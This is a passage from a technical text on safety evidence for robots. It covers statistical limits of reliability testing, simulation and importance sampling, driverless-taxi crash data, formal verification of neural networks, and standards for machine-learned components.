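Software researchers had reached a similar conclusion long before. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered systems such as flight controls, with targets as low as 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. No maker can run the 3 billion hours of testing needed to demonstrate that rate. Butler and Finelli argued that makers cannot avoid this testing by having separate teams write several versions of the program and comparing their outputs. If the versions failed independently, two that each failed once in 30,000 hours would both fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. But somebody has to establish that independence, they argued, and observing how rarely the versions fail together takes as long as testing the complete system.

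*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) makes the argument in terms of probability. Suppose engineers know only that a system has run for t hours without failing, and initially considered every failure rate equally plausible. The probability that it runs for another s hours without failing is then t/(t + s). After a year without failure, it has an even chance of running for a second year without failing. To be 95% sure of one more year, the engineers would need 19 years without failure. Anyone much more confident than this must have had other reasons to trust the system before the test.

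But engineers usually have evidence besides test results. They may have proved parts of the program correct, followed a strict development process, or built ten similar robots with good records. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Littlewood and others later developed, gives credit for such evidence without requiring a complete set of prior beliefs. The engineers state only one belief, such as "we are 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 10⁻⁷". The calculation then assumes the worst case consistent with that belief, in which the rate is exactly 10⁻⁷ if the engineers are right and just above the target of 10⁻⁶ if they are wrong.

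Each failure-free hour makes the lower rate slightly more plausible compared with the higher one. If θ is the prior confidence in a rate of ε or lower, the odds start at θ/(1 − θ), grow by a factor of e^((p − ε)n) over n hours, and have to reach C/(1 − C). Therefore:

n = ln[ C/(1 − C) × (1 − θ)/θ ] / (p − ε)

With 90% prior confidence, the odds start at 9 to 1, and raising them to the required 19 to 1 takes about 830,000 hours, or 35 days instead of 125 for 1,000 robots. With only 50% prior confidence, it takes 3.3 million hours. This is slightly more than the ordinary formula requires, because the method makes very cautious assumptions about anything the engineers did not specify.

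The reduction in testing depends entirely on the 90% figure. To justify that figure, the engineers need something like a record of earlier projects in which such claims proved true at least nine times in ten. A maker of safety relays might have such a record, but a company whose robot runs on a new foundation model almost certainly doesn't. The reply to Butler and Finelli is therefore weakest for robots that run on such models, where it is most needed.

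### What the calculations assume

All these calculations assume that the test hours are independent trials under stable conditions, with unchanged software. Suppose low winter sun through a skylight blinds the warehouse robots' cameras at four in the afternoon. If the 125 days of testing run from April to early August, all 1,000 robots pass, and in December they all begin to fail in the same week. The 3 million test hours don't reveal the problem because every robot was tested in the same building during the same spring and summer.

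Conditions also change when the owner moves the robots from the night shift to the day shift. At night a robot may work for hours without meeting anyone, and those hours count towards the 3 million even though they provide almost no evidence about collisions. Counting encounters with people would be better. If the software changes, the earlier hours may no longer count.

Failures also have to be detected to be counted. If a robot's scanner stops detecting people while the robot is in an empty aisle, there is no accident, and the failure goes unnoticed unless the robot tests itself. Without that self-test, the trial would record a failure-free shift even though the robot could not have stopped for anyone.

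Littlewood and Strigini's even chance also assumes that the engineers know nothing else. Conservative Bayesian inference relies on engineers to report their knowledge honestly. Butler and Finelli's argument is strongest when the software is too complicated to analyse, because testing the whole system is then the only source of evidence. It is weaker for a short program that stops the robot, if an assessor can read the program and a tool can verify it.

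### Choosing difficult situations

Engineers learn little from most hours of running a robot in a warehouse, so in scenario-based testing they describe a type of situation, such as a worker stepping out from behind a rack, and vary its details. These might include the worker's walking speed, distance from the robot and clothing, the light, and the robot's speed and load. Ten values for each of these six details give a million combinations, but about 120 well-chosen tests are enough to include every pair of values at least once, such as every kind of clothing in every kind of light. These tests catch faults that depend on two details together but can miss one that needs three, such as dark clothing, dim light and a load that blocks part of the camera's view.

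Coverage is the share of the combinations on the engineers' list that have been tested. The list may omit situations that occur in the aisle: if nobody listed fire alarms, the robot can reach 100% coverage and still block the exit when an alarm sounds. Engineers also cannot derive a failure rate from a 99.9% pass rate unless they know how often each scenario occurs at work.

Simulation makes it practical to test a robot in large numbers of scenarios. *An Overview of Verification and Validation Challenges for Inspection Robots* points out that experiments which are hard to repeat in a laboratory are easy to repeat in software, and that powerful computers can run billions of randomly varied scenarios. Even that many can't cover every permutation, so the paper recommends concentrating on conditions at the limits of a robot's capabilities, such as extreme wind or temperature, and then repeating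 those tests physically.

An automatic search can find the conditions under which a robot fails. Engineers define a score, such as the smallest gap between the robot and a worker, and a program keeps changing the scenario to reduce it. For example, suppose a robot's scanner triggers the brakes when a worker is 1.0 m away. If she stands still, the robot stops 14 cm from her. If she walks towards it at 0.1 m/s, it stops 4 cm away. The program follows the trend, tries 0.2 m/s, and finds a collision on its third attempt. A tester who checked only for collisions would have recorded the first two runs as passes and missed the shrinking gap. The search works less well when the score doesn't worsen gradually before a failure, as when a camera network recognises a worker at one angle and not at all at the next. If the search finds no failures, the robot may be safe, or the search may have missed the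 scenarios that cause them.

### Estimating rare failures in simulation

Engineers can estimate a probability by simulating rare conditions more often than they occur and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose a robot hits a worker only when she is running, which happens in one encounter in 1,000, and the scanner window is dusty, which it is one time in 20. When both conditions hold, the robot hits her in one encounter in 500. The overall probability of a collision is therefore 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.002, or one in 10 million. To measure it to within 20%, engineers would need 96 collisions, as in the calculation for road deaths. If they simulated the conditions at their real frequencies, that would take about 960 million encounters.

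If they instead make half the workers run and half the windows dusty, a collision occurs about once in 2,000 encounters, and 192,000 encounters are enough. Each collision then counts as 0.0002 of a collision, because running workers are 500 times too common in the simulation and dusty windows 10 times too common. This technique, called importance sampling, greatly reduces the computing needed, but the result depends on the figure of one runner in 1,000, which has to come from a real warehouse. If one worker in 100 runs, collisions are ten times as likely as estimated.

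### Testing the simulator

A simulator can be wrong, so engineers have to validate it against physical measurements. *An Overview of Verification and Validation Challenges for Inspection Robots* advises them to state which aspects the simulation represents well, which it represents less realistically and which it omits, and accepts that some inaccuracy will remain. Its example is radiation, which may gradually degrade a sensor in a strange way that a simulator shows only if someone has programmed it.

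For the warehouse robot, the engineers might begin with single components and compare simulated stopping distances with measured ones at several speeds, with different loads and on different floors. They could then replay recorded encounters in the simulator and check whether the robot makes the same decisions. The most convincing check is to predict the results of new physical tests before running them, because anyone can adjust a simulator until it reproduces old data. The engineers also have to validate the simulator separately for each use. A simulator that predicts braking to the centimetre may produce much cleaner images than a real camera does, which would make it almost useless for estimating how often the robot will overlook a person.

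In a field-trial study that Luckcuck cites, a crude simulation could reproduce 32 of 33 bugs. With so small a sample, the long-run share of missed bugs could be as high as about 16%. The study did not measure how many failures in simulation never happen in reality, which engineers also need to know. A single figure for a simulator's accuracy is not much use because it combines these false alarms, which mostly waste engineers' time, with missed failures, which can injure people.

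For the same reason, engineers can't simply add simulated hours to the 3 million, even though a computer may run them in a day. If the simulated scanner never gathers dust, no number of simulated hours will include a failure caused by dust.

### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis provide the largest body of field evidence on robots that work among the public. By 2015, Google's test cars had driven only 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, too few to draw conclusions about injuries. Waymo, which grew out of that project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The intervals are calculated from the crash counts, treating the human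 rate as exact.

| Crashes with | Waymo | Human drivers, expected | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| An injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84 to 97% |
| An injured cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74 to 94% |
| An injured motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% | 63 to 92% |

The human figures come from police reports and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts them because its cars drive more in dense districts, where crashes are more common. It also raises the figure for all injuries because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

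The reduction in injury crashes varies between cities mostly because human drivers' crash rates do. Waymo's injury-crash rate ranges only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, but the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The reduction is therefore 71% in Phoenix and 90% in San Francisco, although Waymo's cars have slightly more injury crashes per mile in San Francisco. The reduction also varies by type of crash. It is 96% for injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% for rear-end injury crashes.

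A company's account of its own safety needs an outside check. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the insurer-funded US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compares 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human miles. Until June 2025, companies had to report even trivial contact to the federal government, such as a parking-gate arm striking the car, whereas human drivers report far less. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22%.

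By this measure, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. The ratio is 0.32, with a 95% interval from 0.25 to 0.40. For crashes with non-fatal injuries, it is 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32). The agreement with Waymo's own figures is fairly strong evidence of a lower crash rate, because the two analyses handle under-reporting differently, although both rely on Waymo's mileage. Estimates for smaller groups of crashes are much less certain. The crash rate in Austin was slightly higher than that of human drivers, but it is based on two crashes. Three crashes involved cyclists, which gives a ratio of 1.19, but the interval from 0.38 to 3.69 is too wide to support any conclusion.

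### How fair is the comparison?

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the most common criticism, that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers. These critics think the results mainly show that automatic emergency braking works. Waymo replies that the average is the right baseline for measuring its effect on today's roads, and that nobody knows how many miles drunk or sober people drive. The criticism bears more on how large the difference is than on whether there is one. If attentive drivers in new cars had half as many injury crashes as the average driver, the reduction would fall from 82% to about 64%. They would have to be more than five times as safe as average to match the taxis.

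Some of the reduction in injuries occurs because taxis often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to get hurt in a crash. The taxi was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted. Of the crashes with an empty taxi, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of those with someone on board. This reduction can reasonably be counted as a public benefit, unless empty taxis add traffic, but it isn't evidence of better driving.

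The comparison also omits crashes in which nothing touched the taxi, even if the taxi may have contributed to them, because police data leave out uninvolved vehicles in the same way. If a taxi stops abruptly and two other cars collide while avoiding it, the comparison doesn't count that crash against the taxi. This matters if driverless cars cause such crashes more often than human drivers do, which the published rates don't show.

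The figures also do not apply to other places or companies. The comparison leaves out Waymo's passenger trips on freeways, which the company paused in May 2026 to fix problems around construction sites, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. Other companies publish little or no mileage data, and those with poor results have little incentive to do so. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 reportable crashes of driverless cars run by Cruise, General Motors' former driverless-taxi company, but could not calculate a crash rate for lack of mileage data.

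Averages can also hide a specific weakness. According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a driverless-car safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, said such totals can be used for public relations and to play down unusual cases. The NTSB is investigating a crash in which a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. One crash barely changes the rate, but it might reveal a fault that would recur near other schools.

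### What the taxi data say about deaths

Waymo's 271 million miles come close to the 275 million in *Driving to Safety*, but that threshold applies only if there are no deaths. Federal crash reports for June 2025 to May 2026 include one death. According to *Data*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell, and another car then hit the rider and drove off. The crash counts even though the Waymo car may not have been at fault, because the comparison with human drivers ignores fault for both Waymo and human drivers.

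The IIHS data contain no deaths for driverless cars up to the end of 2024. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate is higher than the RAND figure, partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. At that rate, 50 million miles would include about 1.1 fatal crashes, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 33% chance of having none. The absence of deaths is therefore almost no evidence about how driverless cars' rate of fatal crashes compares with that of human drivers.

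At the same rate, there would be about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles. If the taxis had been involved in two, the estimated reduction would be two thirds, but the interval would extend from a 96% reduction to a 20% increase. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. Serious injuries are the best available substitute. A fleet with 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death would be unlikely to cause more deaths, but it could if its rare failures were unusually severe.

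### Robots without a mileage record

Data on exposure are scarce for robots in factories, warehouses and public places. Vasic and Billard's analysis of 32 accidents, for example, gives the shares of operators and maintenance workers among the injured but not the hours each group spent near a robot, so nobody can calculate an accident rate from it. Maintenance workers had 19% of the accidents. If they spent only 5% of the hours, their work was far more dangerous than the operators'.

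Without field data, assessors rely more on physical tests, including tests of whether a robot detects people. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues, 2026) describes the test objects that standards specify. For laser scanners and similar sensors, IEC 61496-3 uses cylinders and cones that represent bodies, legs and other body parts. Testers cover them with a black material that reflects 1.8% of the light, like black corduroy trousers, then with a white one that reflects 80 to 90%, and with one that sends light straight back to the sensor. ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, specifies two dark cylinders, one representing a standing person and the other a person lying down.

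These objects suit a sensor that measures reflected light, because a scanner that detects black corduroy will probably detect most other clothing. They are much less informative about a camera that uses a trained network. The network might detect every worker in the aisle but fail to detect a black cylinder, because it doesn't look like a person. If the developers included pictures of the test in the training data, the network might detect the cylinder but miss a worker in a wheelchair.

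The standards also assume that people are healthy working adults who know the dangers, and they consider harm to one person at a time. Between 2023 and 2025, Memmesheimer and colleagues evaluated three robots in public places: one cleaned a park, one cleaned a pedestrian underpass, and one helped visitors in a library. They found that the standards' assumptions may not hold in public, where children and elderly people may be unaware of the danger and unable to get out of the way. The team's safety experts therefore adapted industrial test procedures for each place, and the differences between the places limited quantitative comparison of the robots.

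Owners of large fleets could collect much better evidence than this. If each of 1,000 warehouse robots worked 4,000 hours a year and met ten people an hour, the fleet would have 40 million encounters a year. A year without an injury would show at 95% confidence that fewer than one encounter in 13 million injures someone, provided that the encounters were varied enough and workers reported every injury. The robots' scanners already measure how close people come, so owners would mainly need to store the distances, speeds and stops and publish them with the accidents.

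## Evidence for components learned from data

Fleet records of this kind are available only after the robots have started work. Before then, the maker of a robot with a trained network needs other evidence that the network behaves acceptably, and the usual software checks provide little. Freezing the network makes its outputs repeatable but doesn't show what they will be for untested inputs.

### Why ordinary software checks say little

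Engineers check a written program in three main ways. They test it against each requirement and trace every piece of code to a requirement that needs it, they read the code, and they measure structural coverage, the share of statements and branches that the tests have executed. All three work because a written rule such as "brake if the distance is below 2.4 m" treats every distance below 2.4 m alike, so a few well-chosen tests are good evidence of how the program behaves at untested distances.

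The code that runs a network is a short loop of multiplications and additions, and almost any input executes all of it. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, and no reviewer can trace an individual weight to the requirement to detect people lying on the floor. *DeepSafe* (2017) notes that developers train and test networks on finite sets of inputs but expect them to generalise to unseen inputs. The number of possible colour images of only 32 by 56 pixels has almost 13,000 digits.

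A network with two neurons is enough to show the problem with coverage. Suppose it sets the warehouse robot's speed v from the distance d to the nearest person:

h₁ = max(0, d − 1)
h₂ = max(0, d − 2)
v = h₁ − h₂

The function max(0, ·) is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so each neuron is either on or off. With these weights, the robot stands still if someone is within 1 m, speeds up as the distance grows from 1 m to 2 m, and drives at 1 m/s beyond 2 m. The warehouse speed limit is 1.2 m/s while anyone is within 4 m.

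Suppose training had instead produced h₂ = max(0, d − 2.5) and v = h₁ − 2h₂. A tester tries distances of 0.5 m and 3 m, and both networks output the correct speeds, 0 and 1 m/s. The two tests execute every line and switch each neuron off and on, so coverage is 100%. At 2.5 m, however, the second network commands 1.5 m/s. A reviewer could find this error in a network of two neurons, but not in one with a million.

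### Checking every input at once

Neural network verification checks whether every input in a given set produces an output in an allowed set. For the two-neuron network, the inputs are all distances from 0 to 4 m and the allowed outputs are speeds up to 1.2 m/s. A verifier proves the property, finds an input that violates it, or runs out of time.

The most direct method goes through every combination of neurons being on or off. Within each combination, the network is a linear formula.

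| First neuron | Second neuron | Distances | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0 to 1 m | 0 |
| On | Off | 1 to 2 m | d − 1, at most 1 m/s |
| On | On | 2 to 4 m | (d − 1) − (d − 2) = 1 m/s |
| Off | On | None, because d would have to be below 1 m and above 2 m | |

The highest speed is 1 m/s, so the property holds. For the faulty network, the second row extends to 2.5 m and gives 1.5 m/s, which is a counterexample. The drawback is state explosion, as in model checking, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of neurons. A network with 300 neurons has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, and *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this growth as the obstacle to verifying larger networks.

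Bound propagation avoids the combinations by calculating a range for each neuron in turn. If d lies between 0 and 4, then h₁ lies between 0 and 3, h₂ lies between 0 and 2, and v lies between −2 and 3. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove anything about 1.2 m/s. They allow h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 0 at the same time, although h₁ = 3 needs a distance of 4 m and h₂ = 0 needs a distance of at most 2 m.

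Better verifiers track how each neuron depends on the input. Over this range, h₁ is never above the line 0.75d, and h₂ is never below the line 0.75(d − 2). The speed is therefore at most 0.75d − 0.75(d − 2), or 1.5 m/s. This is half the earlier bound but still exceeds 1.2 m/s.

Branch and bound then divides the problem and calculates new bounds for each part. If the verifier splits the range at 2 m, the second neuron is off throughout the lower part, where h₁ is at most 0.5d and the speed is at most 1 m/s. In the upper part, both neurons are on and the speed is exactly 1 m/s. This one split proves the property, and the verifier examines two parts instead of four combinations. The savings are much greater in large networks, where many neurons stay on or off for all the inputs in question and never need splitting.

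### ACAS Xu, from days to minutes

The standard test case comes from ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision avoidance system for pilotless aircraft. Its developers built a prototype in which neural networks issue the turn advisories. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 45 networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers. Five inputs describe the state of the aircraft, and five outputs score the possible advisories. Researchers wrote ten properties for these networks. One is that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

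*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a verifier that could handle networks ten times as large as earlier tools could, and tested it on ACAS Xu. The verifier solves the linear part of the problem with the simplex algorithm, the standard method for linear constraints. It waits as long as possible before deciding whether a neuron is on or off, which often makes the decision unnecessary. The original runs still took between seconds and days, and some never finished.

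The same problems are now routine. In the 2026 competition, three verifiers settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of about two minutes each. They proved that the property held in 139 and found counterexamples in the other 47. A counterexample is a situation in which the network gives an unwanted advisory, which does not necessarily lead to a collision. The proofs are more thorough than the check of ACAS X's table at 649 billion points, because they also cover every value between the points.

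### How far the tools have come

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for thirteen verifiers on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

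| Task of the network | Parameters | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Avoiding aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 of 62 |
| Recognising objects from an indoor robot's camera | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 99 of 100 |
| Classifying photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
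| Generating road images for a given distance and estimating the distance | 500,000 to 68 million | 20 of 21 |

The overall figure is inflated because nearly a third of the problems concern the tiny sentence classifier. Without them, the winner solved 91%. It solved 63% of a set of 60 problems chosen to cover a range of difficulty, including some it had previously failed to solve. None of these percentages estimates the share of real networks that engineers could verify, because the people who proposed the benchmarks selected the problems and set the time limits.

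Size alone is also a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest network in the competition classifies photographs and has 138 million parameters, but some of the 18 problems set for it vary only one pixel, which leaves most neurons unchanged. A small network can be harder to verify if thousands of inputs vary at once and many neurons might switch.

Some verifiers gave wrong answers. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for α,β-CROWN. Agate, an early prototype, had 955, partly because of a late bug in the code that prepared its counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had produced it in two months with Claude Code, a programming tool based on a language model. Its clean record is encouraging, but a competition can expose only some of a verifier's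 errors. It would be safer for each verifier to output a proof that a small, separate program can check, and the organisers want to require this in the long term.

Rounding is another difficulty. In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another, because the two rounded differently. Many verifiers also model the network with exact arithmetic, which no robot's processor performs. Engineers can allow for rounding by proving a slightly stricter property, such as a limit of 1.19 m/s instead of 1.2 m/s, and by testing the network on the processor that will run it.

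### When the network steers the robot

A speed limit applies to each output separately. To prove that the robot keeps its distance, a verifier has to analyse the network and the physics together, because each command changes the network's next input. Engineers call this closed-loop verification.

Suppose the sound two-neuron network drives the robot towards a worker who stands still, and sets a new speed every half second. For simplicity, suppose also that the robot changes speed instantly. It starts between 1.5 m and 1.7 m away, so the network commands a speed between 0.5 and 0.7 m/s. A crude verifier that treats the ranges of distance and speed as unrelated calculates that the robot will be between 1.15 m and 1.45 m away after one step, and between 0.925 m and 1.375 m away after two. The verifier therefore can't rule out that the robot comes closer than 1 m.

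In fact the robot never reaches the 1 m mark, because each step halves its remaining distance to it. After two steps it is between 1.125 m and 1.175 m from the worker. The crude calculation went wrong because it combined the highest speed with the shortest distance, although the network commands its highest speed at the longest distance. Such errors accumulate with every step. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, reduces them by representing the possible states as zonotopes, many-sided shapes that preserve relations between quantities such as distance and speed.

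Another approach avoids the steps. Developers train a second network, a safety certificate, to mark a set of states as safe, and then verify that none of these states is dangerous and that the robot can't leave the set. The certificate has the same role as the invariant in a hand-written proof. In the 2026 competition, three verifiers settled all 12 problems of this kind, for systems whose state consists of two to six numbers. In a similar benchmark, tools had to determine whether a small drone stays stable when a network controls it. Two tools solved all 80 problems. The next best solved nine, although the networks had only 275 parameters.

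The drone benchmark replaces the equations of flight with a small network trained to approximate them, so the proofs apply only to the approximation. The warehouse example has the same weakness. It assumes that the worker stands still, that the speed changes instantly and that the value of d is correct, and a proof about the network can't establish any of these assumptions.

### A robust label can still be wrong

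Engineers can't write down the set of all camera images that contain a person, so they usually verify local robustness instead. They choose an image, allow every pixel to change by a small amount, and check whether any combination of changes alters the network's answer.

Suppose the network correctly labels a photograph of a worker standing under a lamp, and a verifier proves that the label stays the same when the brightness of every pixel changes by up to 2/255, or 0.8%. The proof covers an enormous number of images, but they all look like the original photograph. It doesn't cover the worker crouching or the lamp failing. It would also be just as valid if the original label were wrong.

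These sets are small even in the benchmark closest to robot vision. It uses 32-by-56-pixel views of indoor objects and lets the camera move by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turn by a four-thousandth of a degree. At top speed, the warehouse robot travels a hundredth of a millimetre in seven millionths of a second. Solving 99 of the 100 problems therefore establishes very little about what the robot would recognise as it moves down the aisle.

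Larger changes are much harder to withstand. Ladner and colleagues include figures for image classifiers trained for provable robustness on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One network classified 84% of test images correctly, and for 66% the verifier could also prove the answer robust to changes of 2/255. A network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, about 3%, classified 57% correctly, and the verifier could prove robustness to those changes for 35%. Training for greater robustness thus made ordinary mistakes more common, which would be a poor trade-off in a person detector.

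Image generators make it possible to state more useful properties. In one benchmark, a generator produces an image of the view of a vehicle at a given distance, with four other numbers controlling the surroundings, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier can then check whether the estimate is close to the true distance across a range of distances and surroundings. This property is much closer to correct perception, but the result applies to real cameras only if the generator can produce everything a real camera might record, so a generator trained without fog can't help verify a network's behaviour in fog.

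### Robot foundation models

Current verification tools cannot handle robot foundation models. OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, has 7 billion parameters, 50 times as many as the largest network in the 2026 competition. π0, which Physical Intelligence introduced the same year, has about 3.3 billion. Both models are built on transformers, which are difficult to verify. The competition's two dedicated vision transformers have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, so OpenVLA is about 90,000 times the size of the larger one.

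Faster verifiers would close only part of this gap, because someone must also specify what to verify. The speed network's allowed outputs are a range of numbers, but for a model that receives a camera image and the request "bring me something to clean this with", nobody can list the acceptable arm movements for every possible image. Engineers can set limits on speed, force or working area, but a few lines of ordinary code can enforce those without any proof about the model. Some verifiers offer statistical guarantees for larger networks by sampling inputs, but these guarantees are only as good as the sample.

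Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026), in *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, examined more broadly how ready such models are. From the literature on industrial use, they derived 149 criteria in eleven groups, covering matters such as safety, response time, perception, interaction with people and the cost of integration. They assessed 324 models that can handle objects against these criteria. They used a language model to help make the 48,276 judgements and compared its judgements with those of experts.

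Even the best models met only a fraction of the criteria. They typically did well in one or two areas and poorly in the rest, and Kube and colleagues conclude that good benchmark results don't make a model ready for industry. The assessment measures maturity rather than danger, since a model can lose points for being expensive to install. It relies on publications, so it may underrate a company that keeps its safety work private, though an assessor would still need to see that work before approving the model.

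### Evidence from data

If engineers can't verify a network for all inputs, they have to estimate how often it fails on the inputs it will receive. They start by setting requirements for the data, which must include every posture, distance and lighting condition for which the specification limits the miss rate. The requirements should also limit labelling errors, because a network trained on images where half-hidden people are unlabelled may learn to ignore them.

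Developers then need an error rate for each condition. Suppose a person detector produces these results on 10,000 test images:

| Posture | Images | Missed | Miss rate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 9,000 | 9 | 0.1% | 0.05 to 0.2% |
| Crouching | 900 | 9 | 1% | 0.5 to 1.9% |
| Lying down | 100 | 10 | 10% | 5 to 18% |
| All | 10,000 | 28 | 0.28% | 0.19 to 0.40% |

The detector misses one in ten of the people least able to get out of the way, even though its average performance looks respectable. The confidence interval for this group is also the widest, because the test set contains so few of them. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below one in 1,000, developers need about 3,000 images without a miss. Three postures, five distances and four kinds of light make 60 combinations, so showing this for each combination takes about 180,000 images.

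The images also have to be independent. A camera recording 30 frames per second collects 3,000 images of one worker in 100 seconds, but these are hardly better evidence than one image. If developers divide the frames of one video at random between training and testing, the test set will contain near copies of the training images, and the network will appear more accurate than it is. A sound test set uses images of different people than the training set, taken on different days and preferably in different buildings.

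Reusing a test set also weakens the evidence it provides. If developers train 20 networks that are all slightly too unreliable, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing the test by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Developers can avoid this by choosing between networks on one set and keeping another for a single final test, ideally held by someone who did not train the network.

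Test results are evidence only for the conditions in the test set, so developers add detectors for unfamiliar inputs. A common method compares the network's internal response to a new image with its responses to the training images, and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold. The network's confidence score is a less reliable sign of an unfamiliar input, because networks can assign high confidence to wrong answers about images unlike any in their training data.

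The threshold is hard to set. If the detector gives a false alarm on 5% of ordinary images and the camera takes ten a second, the robot gets a false alarm every two seconds on average. Reducing this to one an hour requires a false-alarm rate of one in 36,000 images, and at that setting the detector will miss more of the unfamiliar images it is meant to detect. Developers can measure how many it misses only on the unfamiliar images they thought to collect. The network can also make mistakes on familiar images, as it does with people lying down (see the table), and the detector then gives no alarm.

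### What the standards ask for

Until recently, functional safety standards did not cover evidence for components learned from data. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in January 2024, was the first general attempt to cover it. It classifies a learned component by its use and by how well engineers understand the technology.

The highest usage level covers components that make decisions within a safety function, such as a network that detects people for the protective stop. Lower levels cover components that only influence a safety function indirectly, and components that can't affect it at all. The warehouse robot's foundation model would belong to one of the lower levels. Even if the model can't interfere with the scanner and brakes, it influences the safety function indirectly if it often drives the robot towards people, because the protective stop then operates more often.

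The report then divides technology into three classes. Engineers can develop class I components under existing safety standards. Class II components don't fully fit those standards, but known methods can compensate for the difference. No adequate set of methods is known for class III. A small network with proven output limits might qualify for class II. A foundation model that detects people for the protective stop would be hard to place outside class III, for which the report gives no recognised route to approval.

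A technical report gives guidance and contains no requirements, so a maker can't claim to conform to it. ISO and IEC started work on a successor, TS 22440, to supply the requirements, with further parts for guidance and worked examples. A technical specification ranks below a full international standard, but a maker can claim to conform to it and an assessor can check that claim.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, gives carmakers more specific guidance. It supplements the car industry's standards on faults and on the safety of the intended functionality. Developers start from what the vehicle must do and derive measurable requirements for the learned component, such as a maximum miss rate for pedestrians at 50 m. They then manage data sets much like software, with requirements, a design, verification and maintenance. They also analyse how gaps in the data could lead to harm, and assemble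 the results into an argument that the component is safe enough. The document leaves the acceptable miss rate to developers because that rate depends on the car's other sensors.

In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its method learning assurance. Its guidance, which reached a second issue in March 2024 and which the agency has since begun to turn into rules, adapts the V-shaped process that engineers use for ordinary aircraft software. In that process, they work down from requirements to code and back up through matching tests. Learning assurance adds a second V for data and training, so the diagram resembles a W. Developers do the following:

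1. They define the operating conditions of the learned component and derive data requirements from them.
2. They collect and label the data, check that they are complete and representative, and keep the training and test sets separate.
3. They train the model and verify its accuracy, its stability under small changes and its ability to generalise.
4. They convert the model for the aircraft's computer and verify it again there.
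5. They have the data and the training process checked independently.

The fourth step covers the rounding problem from the 2025 competition and the larger changes from compressing a network to fit a small processor. The third step allows formal verification. EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published a joint report on formal verification in 2023, and Collins contributed the benchmark on the remaining life of aircraft parts. The benchmark's properties include monotonicity, meaning that the prediction must move in the expected direction when certain readings change. Seven tools solved all 62 of the benchmark's problems, so this part of learning assurance is already practical for small networks with physical measurements as inputs.

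### Does a good process make a good network?

All these documents rely heavily on process, so they face the same objection as safety integrity levels for software, that careful work doesn't guarantee a safe product. The objection is stronger for networks. If developers train ten networks on the same data by the same procedure but with different random starting weights, the process records would be identical, yet the networks may differ in how often they miss people lying down, even if their average accuracy is almost the same.

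Aviation manufacturers have relied on strict software processes for decades, with very few accidents attributed to software errors. Defenders of process evidence can cite this record, but it comes from programs that engineers wrote and could read. Trained networks have no comparable history in safety functions.

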